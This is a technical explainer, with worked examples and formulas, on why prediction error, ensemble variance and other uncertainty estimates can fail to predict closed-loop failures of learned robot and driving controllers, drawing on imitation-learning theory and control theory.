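# Why controller prediction error and uncertainty estimates can fail to reveal closed-loop failures of learned controllers

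## Prediction error, uncertainty and failure in a feedback loop

A learned controller is a trained model, alone or combined with fixed control rules, that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions such as a steering angle or the closing of a gripper. Robotics papers usually call it a policy. Self-driving cars, drones and robot arms can all run on learned controllers. Engineers commonly check these controllers using prediction error, which is the distance between the model's output and the correct output, and an uncertainty estimate, which measures how uncertain the model's output is.

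Prediction error and uncertainty are both estimated for one moment at a time. Whether a car stays in its lane depends on how hundreds of consecutive outputs change its motion, and on how that motion changes the images the model receives next. A controller can therefore leave the road even if its error is small at every moment, or finish the drive without trouble despite a few very large errors.

### One cycle of the loop

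Take a car that keeps its lane with a forward camera. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write such a system out step by step. At time t the car has a state x(t), which includes its position, its speed, its heading relative to the lane and its distance d from the lane's centre. The camera takes an image. A perception model h, here a neural network that finds lane markings, turns the image into an estimate of d. Fog, rain and lighting change the image even when the car's state stays the same, so the estimate also depends on the environment, e. A control rule g turns the estimate into steering, throttle and brake. The car's dynamics f then carry it to its next state, and the camera takes its next image from there. In one line:

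x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

The loop is closed because the network's output at one step helps determine its input at the next. Many lane-keeping systems merge h and g into a single network that maps pixels directly to a steering angle, which does not change the loop.

In an open-loop, or offline, test, the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Engineers play a recording into the network and compare its outputs with the right answers. If the network steers towards the kerb at frame 100, frame 101 still shows the road from wherever the original driver was, usually the middle of the lane.

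### What a model can be wrong about

Prediction error needs a correct value to compare with, and the choice of that value depends on the model's job.

A perception model estimates the present state, and its error is the difference between that estimate and the true state. For example, if the model places the car 20 cm left of centre when it is really 50 cm left, the error is 30 cm. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models the perceived world as the true world plus an error term, and separates misdetection from measurement noise.

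Other models, called "world models", predict the next state so that a planner can try out actions before the machine takes them. The error is the distance between the predicted and the true state, often several steps ahead. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) averages the squared error over ten steps and every state variable.

A network that outputs steering directly gives no state estimate to check, so engineers compare its action with an expert's. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measures error as the average absolute difference between the network's steering angle and the human driver's over a recorded drive. The driver's angle varies even on a straight road, so the recorded angle is only one of several acceptable angles.

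Some robustness tests use an even looser measure. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) disturb the camera image and measure how far the steering moves from the same network's output for the clean image. This measures the effect of the disturbance but does not show whether the steering on the clean image was right.

On the road, the correct value needed to calculate prediction error isn't available, so engineers use uncertainty estimates. An uncertainty estimate is a number, produced by a model or a group of models, that indicates how uncertain an output is. A common source is an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement serves as the estimate. Engineers hope the estimate will rise on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as night images given to a network trained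 on daytime ones. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the field has no agreed definition of such inputs and that classifiers are often confidently wrong on them.

### What counts as a failure

The definition of closed-loop failure leaves the model's accuracy out altogether. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, start from a failure set O, which contains every state the machine must not enter. For a taxiing aircraft, O is everywhere off the runway. Let ζ(s) be the state that the machine reaches s seconds after it starts from state x under controller π. Then:

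the run from x fails within horizon T if ζ(s) lies in O for some s between 0 and T.

If a robot has a task to finish, a run also fails when the task is still undone at time T. The backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which the machine enters O within the horizon. Researchers can compute this set for machines with few state variables.

Engineers choose both O and T, and these choices affect whether a run counts as a failure. For the lane-keeping car, Miao and colleagues include in O every state in which the car's offset from the centre is at least half the lane's width, so almost half the car can be over the line before it counts as a failure. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, require the whole car to stay inside the lane. Their simulated lane is 3.5 m wide and their car is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, so the car can move up to 0.668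 m from the centre. The rule used by Miao and colleagues would put the limit at 1.75 m in the same lane. A longer horizon T gives the machine more time to enter O, and also more time to finish a task.

A component-level error is a mistake by one module, judged without regard to its effect on the whole system. A wrong estimate of the lane offset is one example, whether or not the car leaves the lane. Chakraborty and Bansal note that, for a fast drone, the same prediction error can be far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway. *MoDitector* (2025) tested this difference directly by adding random noise to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules. The noise did little to make the whole system fail unless it was extreme.

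### Four combinations

Error can be small or large, and the run can stay safe or fail, which makes four cases. Ul Haq and colleagues counted all of them. They took three public steering networks and generated 90 simulated driving scenarios. Each network went through each scenario twice, once offline on images labelled with the correct steering angle and once in closed loop, with the network steering. They called a run failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane's centre. For the error they chose a matching limit of 2.5° on average, the steering error that would carry a car at 30 km/h one metre off course in 2.7 seconds. Added up over the three networks, the 270 results fall out like this:

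| | Run stayed safe | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Average error below 2.5° | 44 | 150 |
| Average error 2.5° or more | 2 | 74 |

In some cases, the error is small and the run is safe. Ghalan and colleagues trained a small network on simulated clear, foggy, night and low-sun images. On their highway route, fog shifted the network's average steering by less than their tolerance, and the car stayed within about 11 cm of the centre.

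*Small error, failed run.* In one scenario from Ul Haq and colleagues, the network's error stayed below 1° on every single image, and the car still ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane's centre. The errors had added up. Ghalan and colleagues give the arithmetic for a steady steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds. At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, the car drifts sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L.

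At 20 mph, an error of about 0.84° uses up the whole 0.668 m margin in 1.85 seconds, yet few people would worry about an error that small in a table of test scores.

A controller can make large prediction errors and still drive safely. A steering spike that reverses sign within a few frames has little effect on the car's path. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst frame, but this rejected networks that drive cleanly, and no choice of threshold fixed the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues report a case from a full-size car on a real street, though one without lane markings. Artificial raindrops on the camera image changed the offline steering command by more than half a turn of the wheel at worst, yet the car completed its route with the raindrops at their highest strength.

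On the same street, artificial snowflakes caused the largest average steering deviation of any camera disturbance. At four of the five snowflake strengths, the steering swung so violently at the start that the run could not begin.

In the table, 74 of the 76 runs with a large average error failed, and the two exceptions hardly count because the road ended before the car had drifted far enough. This is limited evidence that large errors predict failure in general, because these networks drove badly and failed in 224 of 270 runs, leaving few safe runs in which a large error could have proved harmless. The error was also averaged over a whole drive. Such an average tends to be large only when the error persists, and persistent error is the kind that pushes a car out of its lane. When error is measured frame by frame, as in the first attempt by Ghalan and colleagues, large errors also occur in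 safe runs.

Of the 194 runs in the table with a small average error, 150 failed, so a good offline score gave almost no assurance that a run would succeed. On the real street, Lambertenghi and colleagues found a moderate link between offline steering deviation and failure rate, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would mean identical rankings). But none of the five disturbance settings with the highest failure rate were among the five with the largest offline deviation, so prediction error can be related to failure and still miss the worst cases.

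### Two wrong verdicts

A check that treats a small prediction error as proof of safety, and a large one as proof of danger, can be wrong in two ways. A *missed failure* is a run that passes the check and then fails. A *needless alarm* is a run that the check flags although it would have ended safely. Checks based on uncertainty estimates can make both mistakes too. An ensemble gives no warning when its members agree on the same wrong lane offset, and its members can disagree sharply when any of their proposed steering angles would work.

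A missed failure can mean a crash. A needless alarm may stop a car in traffic or lead a company to discard a controller that drives well, and people will soon switch off a system that raises many of them. Engineers can move the alarm threshold to reduce one kind of mistake while allowing more of the other, but no threshold removes both if the score it is applied to ranks the runs in the wrong order.

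### Failure detectors and fallback controllers

A failure detector is a program that raises an alarm during operation when it calculates that the system will fail or is already failing. A fallback controller is a safer mode or controller that takes over after the alarm. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) describes the simplest form of this pair. The detector labels each camera image 0 or 1, and the fallback replaces the ordinary controller when the label is 1. The fallback may be slower or need more computation, or it may stop the machine or hand control to a human operator.

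A draft Indian standard for lane-keeping cars, from the Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI), defines a fallback called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", a procedure for minimising risk in traffic. The car performs it automatically when the driver ignores a request to take over, or after a severe failure of the vehicle or its lane-keeping system.

An alarm prevents a failure only if an effective response follows. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that the response has to come while it can still work, and that a single faulty sensor can disable both the ordinary controller's safeguards and the fallback. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that responds to an alarm by landing on a busy road, which replaces one hazard with another. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore has the controller plan ahead, so that a route into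 a safe recovery set stays open before any alarm sounds. The paper notes that few projects had tried to build detectors into a complete perception and control system.

### Why engineers use stand-ins

Prediction error and uncertainty remain popular mostly because offline tests take less time and effort than closed-loop tests. An offline test needs a recording, a set of correct answers and some computer time, and the same recording can be reused for every new version of the model. Closed-loop tests must be run again for each version. A single simulated scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer, and their 700-odd scenarios took about 350 hours. Lambertenghi and colleagues spent more than 48 hours driving on public roads, spread over several months. Measuring a failure rate directly also requires failures, so developers of lane-keeping systems test the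 model alone first and then run most whole-system tests in simulation, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes.

A moving car cannot compute its prediction error because, as Miao and colleagues note, it has no access to its true state. It can compute an uncertainty estimate from the camera image alone, which is a further reason to use uncertainty. During operation, uncertainty therefore serves as a proxy for error, which is itself a proxy for failure, and either proxy can be wrong.

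Several kinds of evidence help show how often prediction error and uncertainty estimates miss closed-loop failures. Control theory explains why a feedback loop amplifies some errors and damps others. Researchers have computed the states that lead to failure for a taxiing aircraft and compared them with maps of error and uncertainty. Controlled experiments change where or how a model errs, and comparisons across many trained models test whether offline scores predict which models drive better. Trials on robots and simulated cars show how detectors perform in use, while accident and recall records cover vehicles already on public roads.

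## Theory: how feedback magnifies some errors and absorbs others

A loop with a single state variable is enough to show most of the theory. Let x(t) be a machine's deviation at step t from where it ought to be, such as a car's offset from the centre of its lane. A controller that makes no mistakes leaves a fraction λ of the deviation after each step. A controller that does make mistakes also adds an error δ(t), so

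x(t+1) = λx(t) + δ(t).

If the machine starts with no deviation, applying this rule repeatedly gives

x(t) = δ(t−1) + λδ(t−2) + λ²δ(t−3) + …

Every past error still has an effect, but that effect is multiplied by λ at each step. At λ = 0.9, the effect halves in about seven steps.

Suppose the controller is wrong by 0.05 at every step, in the same direction. The deviation grows until the 10% of it that the loop removes each step equals the 0.05 that the controller adds, at x = 0.5. In general, a constant error δ settles at δ/(1 − λ). Because of this buildup, a small, steady steering error can do more harm than a large, brief spike. If the error alternates in sign instead, successive errors largely cancel, and the deviation settles into a swing of about 0.026 either way, which is δ/(1 + λ). An offline test that measures the size of the error gives 0.05 in both cases, although the constant error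 moves the machine 19 times as far.

Engineers need to know λ as well as the recorded errors to tell which errors will do damage, because constant errors are not always the ones that build up. If λ = −0.9, the controller overcorrects and the machine swings to the other side at every step. A constant error of 0.05 then causes a deviation that settles at 0.026, while an error of the same size that alternates in sign causes one that grows to 0.5.

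The size of λ matters more than its sign. When |λ| is below 1, errors no larger than ε can move the machine at most ε/(1 − |λ|) from where it started. At λ = 1, the effects of errors don't fade, so a constant error of 0.05 takes the deviation to 1 in 20 steps. When |λ| is above 1, the deviation caused by a single error keeps growing even if the controller never makes another.

Real machines have several state variables, and λ becomes a matrix Φ. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, works out what happens when engineers deploy a network whose parameters differ from their best values by θ̃. The machine settles away from its ideal path by roughly

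Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃,

where Λ measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the next state. The factor (I − Φ)⁻¹ replaces 1/(1 − λ), and it can be large in some directions and small in others. Two errors of equal size can therefore have very different effects if one of them pushes the machine in a direction that the loop corrects slowly. The formula holds only near the operating point, and Lippi assumes that a separate baseline controller keeps the loop stable whatever the network's parameters are. Without that baseline, the network's errors can change Φ itself, which is how a very small error can end in failure.

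### A large error that is safe and a small one that is not

Take a machine that is unstable when left alone:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

where u is the control action. The expert, which could be a human or an existing controller, applies u = −0.7x and so halves the deviation at every step. The machine fails when |x| reaches 1. All the training data come from the expert's runs, in which |x| never exceeds 0.05.

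Controller A always adds 0.1 to the expert's action. Its loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.1, which settles at 0.2 from any safe start. The constant error would have to reach 0.5 to make the machine fail.

Controller B applies u = −0.15x, which pushes in the right direction but too weakly. Its action differs from the expert's by 0.55|x|. This difference is at most 0.0275 on the training data, and it shrinks as the expert brings the deviation towards zero. Over a 62-step expert run that starts at 0.05, B's average error is about 0.0009, less than a hundredth of A's. But when B controls the machine, the loop is x(t+1) = 1.05x(t), so the deviation grows by 5% a step. From a start of 0.05, it passes 1 at step 62.

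B has the lower prediction error, but its loop is unstable. A's error adds a constant push to a loop that still halves the deviation at every step. B's error is proportional to the deviation, so it changes λ from 0.5 to 1.05, and the deviation grows by 5% at every step.

B's error eventually becomes large, overtaking A's at step 27, but by then x is about 0.19. That is nearly four times the largest deviation in the training data, so no recording of the expert contains the states where B is badly wrong. A short closed-loop test would also miss the problem, because x is still only 0.57 after 50 steps. An uncertainty estimate may not help either, since the members of an ensemble trained on the same recordings can all produce B's weak correction.

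### Models that look alike until someone closes the loop

Control engineers faced this problem long before they used neural networks, when they had to decide whether a simplified model of a machine was good enough for designing its controller. They often describe a linear machine by its transfer function, a formula in a variable s that gives the machine's response to any input. The machine's poles are the values of s that make the formula's denominator zero. Each pole contributes a term to the response, which dies away if the pole's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. Under unity feedback, the machine's input is the desired output minus the actual output, so a machine with transfer function P has the closed-loop transfer function P/(1 + P).

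Two comparisons with the machine 100/(s+1) show how little an open-loop test can say about the closed loop:

| Machine compared with 100/(s+1) | Open loop, constant input | Unity feedback | Vinnicombe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²) | Outputs never differ by more than about 4.5% of the final value | Unstable, whereas 100/(s+1) is stable | 0.89 |
| 100/(s−1) | Output grows without limit, whereas that of 100/(s+1) settles | Both stable, settling within about 1% of the target | 0.02 |

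The machine in the upper row differs from 100/(s+1) only by two lags of 25 milliseconds each, about what a slow sensor and a slow motor might add. Nobody would notice the lags when the input doesn't depend on the output. Under feedback, each correction arrives late and pushes the output further past the target. The closed loop has poles near 1.5 ± 44i, so the output oscillates about seven times a second and its amplitude doubles roughly every half second. The lagged machine would be stable with a gain of 80 instead of 100.

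In the lower row, the two systems behave very differently in open loop because 100/(s−1) is unstable. Feedback with a gain of 100 makes them respond almost identically, with closed-loop poles at −101 for the stable system and −99 for the unstable one.

Engineers therefore wanted a distance between machines that is small when the same controller works on both. In 1981, Zames and El-Sakkary proposed the gap metric, which compares the sets of all bounded input-output pairs that each machine allows, rather than the machines' outputs for the same input. An unstable machine also has such pairs, because a well-chosen input can keep its output bounded, so it can be close to a stable machine in this metric.

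The last column of the table uses a later version by Vinnicombe. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, describes it as a distance between two transfer functions that also works as a generalised stability margin. Apart from a side condition that both pairs in the table meet, the distance is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) × √(1 + |P₂|²) ).

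The measure runs from 0 to 1. Where both machines respond strongly, the denominator is large, so a difference between them adds little to the measure. For the lagged machine, the measure is largest at around 10 cycles a second, where the response of 100/(s+1) has fallen to about 1.5 and the lags have almost reversed the timing of the output.

A controller with a given margin on one machine will stabilise every machine whose distance from the first is less than that margin. Unity feedback around 100/(s+1) has a margin of about 0.71. The unstable machine is only 0.02 away, so the same feedback stabilises it. The guarantee does not cover the lagged machine, which is 0.89 away, and in this case the loop is unstable.

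Like a model that leaves out the two lags, a learned world model can have an average prediction error of a few per cent and still miss a short delay that determines whether the loop is stable. Calculating the distance in this form requires linear models of both machines, and engineers don't have one for a camera feeding a neural network.

### Training on the expert's states and acting on one's own

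Controller B shows what can go wrong in imitation learning, in which a model learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the model predicts the expert's action from each observation. The expert's actions determine which states appear in the training data, but after deployment the model's own actions determine which states it encounters. These states therefore drift away from the training data (distribution shift), and the model's errors may grow as they do (compounding error).

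Lippi points out that engineers must keep a stabilising controller switched on while they collect data from an unstable machine. That controller reacts to disturbances, so its actions are correlated with them in the recordings. A network trained on these recordings can learn the effect of a gust or a bump as part of the machine's own behaviour.

Ross and Bagnell gave the standard account of compounding error in 2010. Suppose a cloned controller picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured on the expert's states. In the worst case, one wrong action takes it to a state the expert never visited, and it gets every later step wrong. A mistake at step t of a run with H steps then spoils the remaining H − t steps, so the expected number of lost steps per run is about εH²/2. With 1,000 steps per run and one mistake per 10,000 steps, about one run in ten contains a mistake, but the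 average loss across all runs is about 50 steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) restate this quadratic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and note that it is tight, since a three-state problem can reach it. The bound describes the worst case, and in many machines errors do less harm. In the scalar example above, the expert halves any deviation at each step, so the effect of a single wrong push soon fades if the expert then takes over.

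DAgger, a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, uses this. The learned controller runs the machine, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these labels to the training data, retrain and repeat. With controller B, DAgger would soon collect states such as x = 0.3, where B applies −0.045 and the expert's label is −0.21. The loss bound falls from order H² to order μH, where μ is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, μ can be as large as H, and the bound is again of order H². DAgger also needs an expert who will keep labelling, often while an unfinished controller runs the machine.

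For over a decade, many researchers took the difference between H² and μH as evidence that cloning from recordings is fundamentally worse than learning with an expert on call. Foster and colleagues showed that much of it comes from the way the older analysis scores mistakes. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action and which is already standard in practice. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that the loss is at most of order

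R × log|Π| / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of controllers the training can choose from, and n is the number of recorded runs. H does not appear. If each step can earn one unit of reward, then R = H and the loss grows linearly, as DAgger's does in favourable cases.

The proof is based on whole runs rather than single steps. Until the learned controller first disagrees with the expert, both visit the same states, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever one is acting. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R, so the expected loss is at most R times that chance, and errors do not compound.

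The result requires that the set of candidate controllers include one that matches the expert exactly, and that the controller use the same parameters at every time step, as almost all neural controllers do. If each time step has its own parameters, DAgger can still do better. If the expert's actions are random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with H². Foster and colleagues also warn that practical issues such as a poorly matched model class may give an interactive expert advantages that the theorem doesn't capture.

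The main difficulty for robots is that the proof treats any departure from the expert's exact action as an error. A chess program can pick the expert's exact move, but a steering network will almost never output the expert's exact angle. Controller B matches the expert only at x = 0, so by this measure it is wrong at every step of almost every run, however small its error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a simple regression problem, in which a model can learn a smooth function from n noiseless examples to within an error of order 1/n and still have a 100% chance of missing the exact value. A bound based on exact agreement therefore gives no useful guarantee when actions are continuous.

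### Exponential errors on stable machines

Simchowitz and colleagues asked how badly errors can compound when everything else is favourable. Their expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. The machine's dynamics are smooth and free of noise, but the training algorithm doesn't know them. The algorithm receives n recorded expert runs and can't try anything on the machine or ask the expert for more.

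The machine must also be stable in a strong sense. If two runs start from different states x(1) and x′(1) and receive different actions u and u′, then for constants C and ρ < 1,

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖.

This is the error recursion for many variables, with ρ in place of λ. The effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues require this decay both when the machine runs on its own and when the expert controls it.

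They then require the learned controller to choose its action from the current state alone. Its average action must change smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds must be the same in every state. An ordinary network trained to minimise squared error has this form.

Under these assumptions, some training method can bring the error on the expert's states down to order ε = n^(−s/k), where s reflects how smooth the expert's behaviour is and k how many variables it depends on. More recordings make ε as small as anyone likes. But for every method that returns a controller of the restricted kind, there is at least one machine and expert for which the loss during operation is at least of order

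1.05ᴴ × ε,

up to a ceiling that depends on how steep and how sharply curved the controller may be. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The large losses occur with a fixed probability, so a few freak runs do not account for them. The bound also covers methods that know the cost function, as long as they learn only from the recordings.

It may seem odd that errors can grow exponentially on a machine that damps every disturbance. The construction behind the proof shows how. With one choice of its constants, there are two possible machines, each with state variables p and q:

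Machine 1: p(t+1) = 1.2p + 0.3q + u₁, and q(t+1) = −0.3p + 0.6q + u₂.

Machine 2: p(t+1) = −0.95p + 0.3q + u₁, and q(t+1) = 0.6q + u₂.

Both machines are stable without control. Each has its own expert, and both experts bring p to zero in one step. When p is already zero, both apply u₁ = −0.3q and u₂ = 0, so their recordings look identical. In the part of the state space where the two machines differ, the recordings contain only states with p = 0, so they don't show how to act when p is nonzero.

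A controller that copies the experts on these states must apply u₁ = −0.3q + ap for some number a. The term −0.3q cancels the effect of q on p, which had kept p from growing on machine 1. Without that effect, each step multiplies p by 1.2 + a on machine 1 and by −0.95 + a on machine 2. Machine 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and machine 2 only if a lies between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes the magnitude of p grow by 7.5% a step on either machine.

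In a separate part of the state space, the expert must cancel a curved function exactly to bring p to zero. A model that has learned this function with a small error leaves p slightly off zero, and p then grows.

Doing nothing (u = 0) stabilises both machines but does not imitate the expert, and no linear control law that matches the recordings stabilises both. Simchowitz and colleagues remark that this connects the result to the gap metric.

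They trained networks on a version of this system. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the closed-loop deviation rose. Random actions did better than every trained controller. The random actions moved the machine further at first, but its own stability kept the deviation from building up.

If the machine is unstable on its own and only the expert keeps it stable, the factor rises to 2ᴴ, which passes a million after 20 steps. This applies to every type of controller and every training method that uses only expert recordings. However, the proof requires a machine with many state variables. For runs of 100 steps it needs at least 43, more than most vehicles studied in this field have. In an unstable system with one state variable, the right controller can avoid the exponential growth.

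### Controllers that escape, and data that help

The 1.05ᴴ bound applies only to controllers that are smooth, have no memory and add the same randomness everywhere. The construction can fail if any of these restrictions is dropped, as Simchowitz and colleagues show with a one-variable example. The machine is x(t+1) = ±ρx(t) + u(t), where ρ is known and greater than 1 but the sign is unknown. No smooth, deterministic controller that uses only the current x can handle both signs. A controller that alternates between u = −ρx and u = +ρx brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two must be right. A controller with memory can work out the sign from the machine's last move. A controller that chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a 50% chance of reaching zero at each step. A controller with no memory and no randomness can also succeed if it switches abruptly between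 the two actions as |x| crosses a series of thresholds.

This would be an unsafe way to drive a car, because each wrong guess more than doubles the deviation. But two popular methods in robotics share some of its features. Diffusion policies generate each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so their randomness can depend on the state. In action chunking, the model predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before observing the state again, so the later actions depend on an earlier state. On the difficult test system, diffusion policies did better than plain behaviour cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. However, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for a broad class of smooth random controllers, the loss in operation can still shrink more slowly than the error on expert data as the number of recordings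 grows.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a firmer result for chunking. If the machine is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert's run, summed over all steps, is at most a constant times the squared error on expert data, however long the run. While a chunk plays out, the controller cannot react to its own earlier mistakes, and the machine's natural stability shrinks them. The chunks can be fairly short, because the necessary length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the machine and the controller. The guarantee holds only if the machine carries out the whole chunk. Predicting eight actions but using only one before predicting again doesn't help.

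In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. The controllers saw the full state of the simulation, so the common explanation that chunking makes up for missing information cannot fully account for the improvement.

Chunking would not help with a system like the one in the scalar example, where any deviation grows by 20% a step while the controller acts without new observations. It suits robot arms better, because many of them have a fast low-level controller that tracks a commanded position, so the system that the learned controller commands is already stable.

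For machines that are unstable on their own, the training data have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the intended actions. The data then show the expert recovering from small disturbances. In the scalar example, noise of up to 0.25 would spread the recorded states out to 0.5. Controller B's error there is 0.275, ten times its largest error on the original recordings, so training would penalize it heavily.

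Adding noise works because it enters the machine at the same point as a controller's mistakes, so it spreads the states most in the directions in which mistakes grow most. Some of the recorded runs must stay free of noise, because on a nonlinear machine the noisy runs drift away from the path the expert would normally take. A controller trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that no amount of extra data removes. In simulated running tasks, this method matched or beat DAgger and other methods that need repeated rounds of data collection. The result agrees with an earlier theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth when the expert's own states are spread widely and smoothly enough.

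### How common the problem is

These lower bounds show that a small error on expert data does not in general guarantee a safe controller, even with a stable machine, a smooth expert and any finite number of perfect recordings. But each bound concerns the worst machine in a family that the researchers constructed for the proof. The figure of 1.05 comes from that construction, not from measurements of a robot, and a factory arm or a delivery drone may behave very differently.

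Theory also identifies when the problem goes away. If the learned controller and the real machine together form a stable loop, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the error on expert data, where L limits how steeply the controller's action changes with the state. Prediction error is then a useful guide, although the factor can still be large when ρ is close to 1. The difficulty is that nobody can confirm this condition from recordings of the expert. It depends on how the real machine responds to the learned controller, including in states the expert never visited.

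Experiments show that exponential growth is not universal in continuous control. Foster and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated walking robot on tasks of different lengths, and the loss relative to the expert, as a share of the total reward, did not increase with task length. Researchers have to measure closed loops to find out what share of real controllers behave like A, like B or like this walker.

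## What uncertainty estimates measure and what they leave out

Controller B had a weakness that engineers could not have found from any recording of the expert, so they would like a warning when such a controller leaves the states in its training data. Whether an uncertainty estimate provides that warning depends on what it measures.

Some of the uncertainty in a prediction, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise in the data. If rain blurs a lane marking, two images taken from the same spot can suggest different lane offsets, however many images the model has learned from. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, arises because the training data contained too few similar examples. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, explain that unlimited data would remove epistemic uncertainty and unlimited sensing would remove aleatoric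 uncertainty.

*JUCAL* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating image classifiers and similar models, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in an ensemble. The uncertainty is noise if every member gives all the classes equal probability, and ignorance if each member puts all its probability on one class but the members disagree on which.

### How engineers compute the scores

For an ensemble variance, engineers train M models on the same task from different random starting weights. They give all of them the same input, average the outputs to get μ, and then average the squared distances from μ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this for world models, where s is the state and a is the action:

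u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖².

In many ensembles, each model also predicts a noise level. Suppose three models estimate a car's distance from the lane's centre as 18, 20 and 22 cm, each with a noise level of 5 cm. The spread of the three estimates, a standard deviation of about 1.6 cm, estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the 5 cm estimates the noise.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of the network's connections at each training step to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during operation. Lee and colleagues pass the same camera image through the network several times, with a new random selection each time, and use the spread of the resulting actions as the ignorance part of the uncertainty. A separate output of the network estimates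 the noise. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, control returns to the expert.

A generative policy, such as a diffusion policy, can produce a different action each time it receives the same observation. Engineers can sample 20 actions, for example, and use their variance as an uncertainty score. This needs no extra network, but the variance reflects both gaps in what the model has learned and any variation in the expert's behaviour.

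Feature distance doesn't use the output at all. In its later layers, a network has reduced an image to a much shorter list of numbers, called features. Engineers compute the mean m and covariance S of the features of the training images, and score a new image with features z by its Mahalanobis distance:

√( (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m) ).

The covariance gives more weight to departures in directions where the training images varied little. Sinha and colleagues explain that researchers often use features because distances between raw images are hard to model.

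Curvature-based scores look at the network's weights. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that many different sets of weights would fit the same training data. Their score, SCOD, measures how much the output for a new input would change if the weights moved in ways that the training data leave open. It takes three steps:

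1. For each training input, compute how the output responds to a small change in every weight. Averaged over the data, these responses give the Fisher information matrix F, which shows which weight changes affect the training outputs most.
2. Compress F. It has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too big to store for a network with millions of weights. SCOD multiplies it by random matrices to get a small "sketch" and recovers the most important directions from that.
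3. During operation, compute the same responses for the new input and remove the part that lies along those directions. The size of what remains is the score.

In full, the score is Tr(F_x Σ), where F_x is the Fisher matrix for the new input alone and

Σ = ½ ( M F + I/(2ε²) )⁻¹.

M is now the number of training inputs, and ε sets how far the weights can vary in directions that the data give no information about.

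SCOD needs only one trained network, yet it often matched or beat an ensemble of five at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar inputs included white wines for a model trained on red wines, and, for a network that processes images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft's wing, images taken at times of day not in its training data. Sharma and colleagues left adapting the score to the control task for future work.

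### Models that agree on the same mistake

In the earlier example of the unstable machine x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), we can replace controller B with an ensemble of three controllers: u = −0.14x, u = −0.15x and u = −0.16x. At x = 0.05, their actions are −0.0070, −0.0075 and −0.0080, with a standard deviation of about 0.00041. The expert's action there is −0.035, so the ensemble's average is wrong by 0.0275, or 67 times the standard deviation. x diverges under all three controllers, growing by 6%, 5% and 4% a step respectively.

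Three good controllers with gains of −0.69, −0.70 and −0.71 would disagree by the same amount as the failing ensemble in every state, but each would roughly halve the deviation at every step. An engineer who saw only the disagreement could not tell which ensemble fails.

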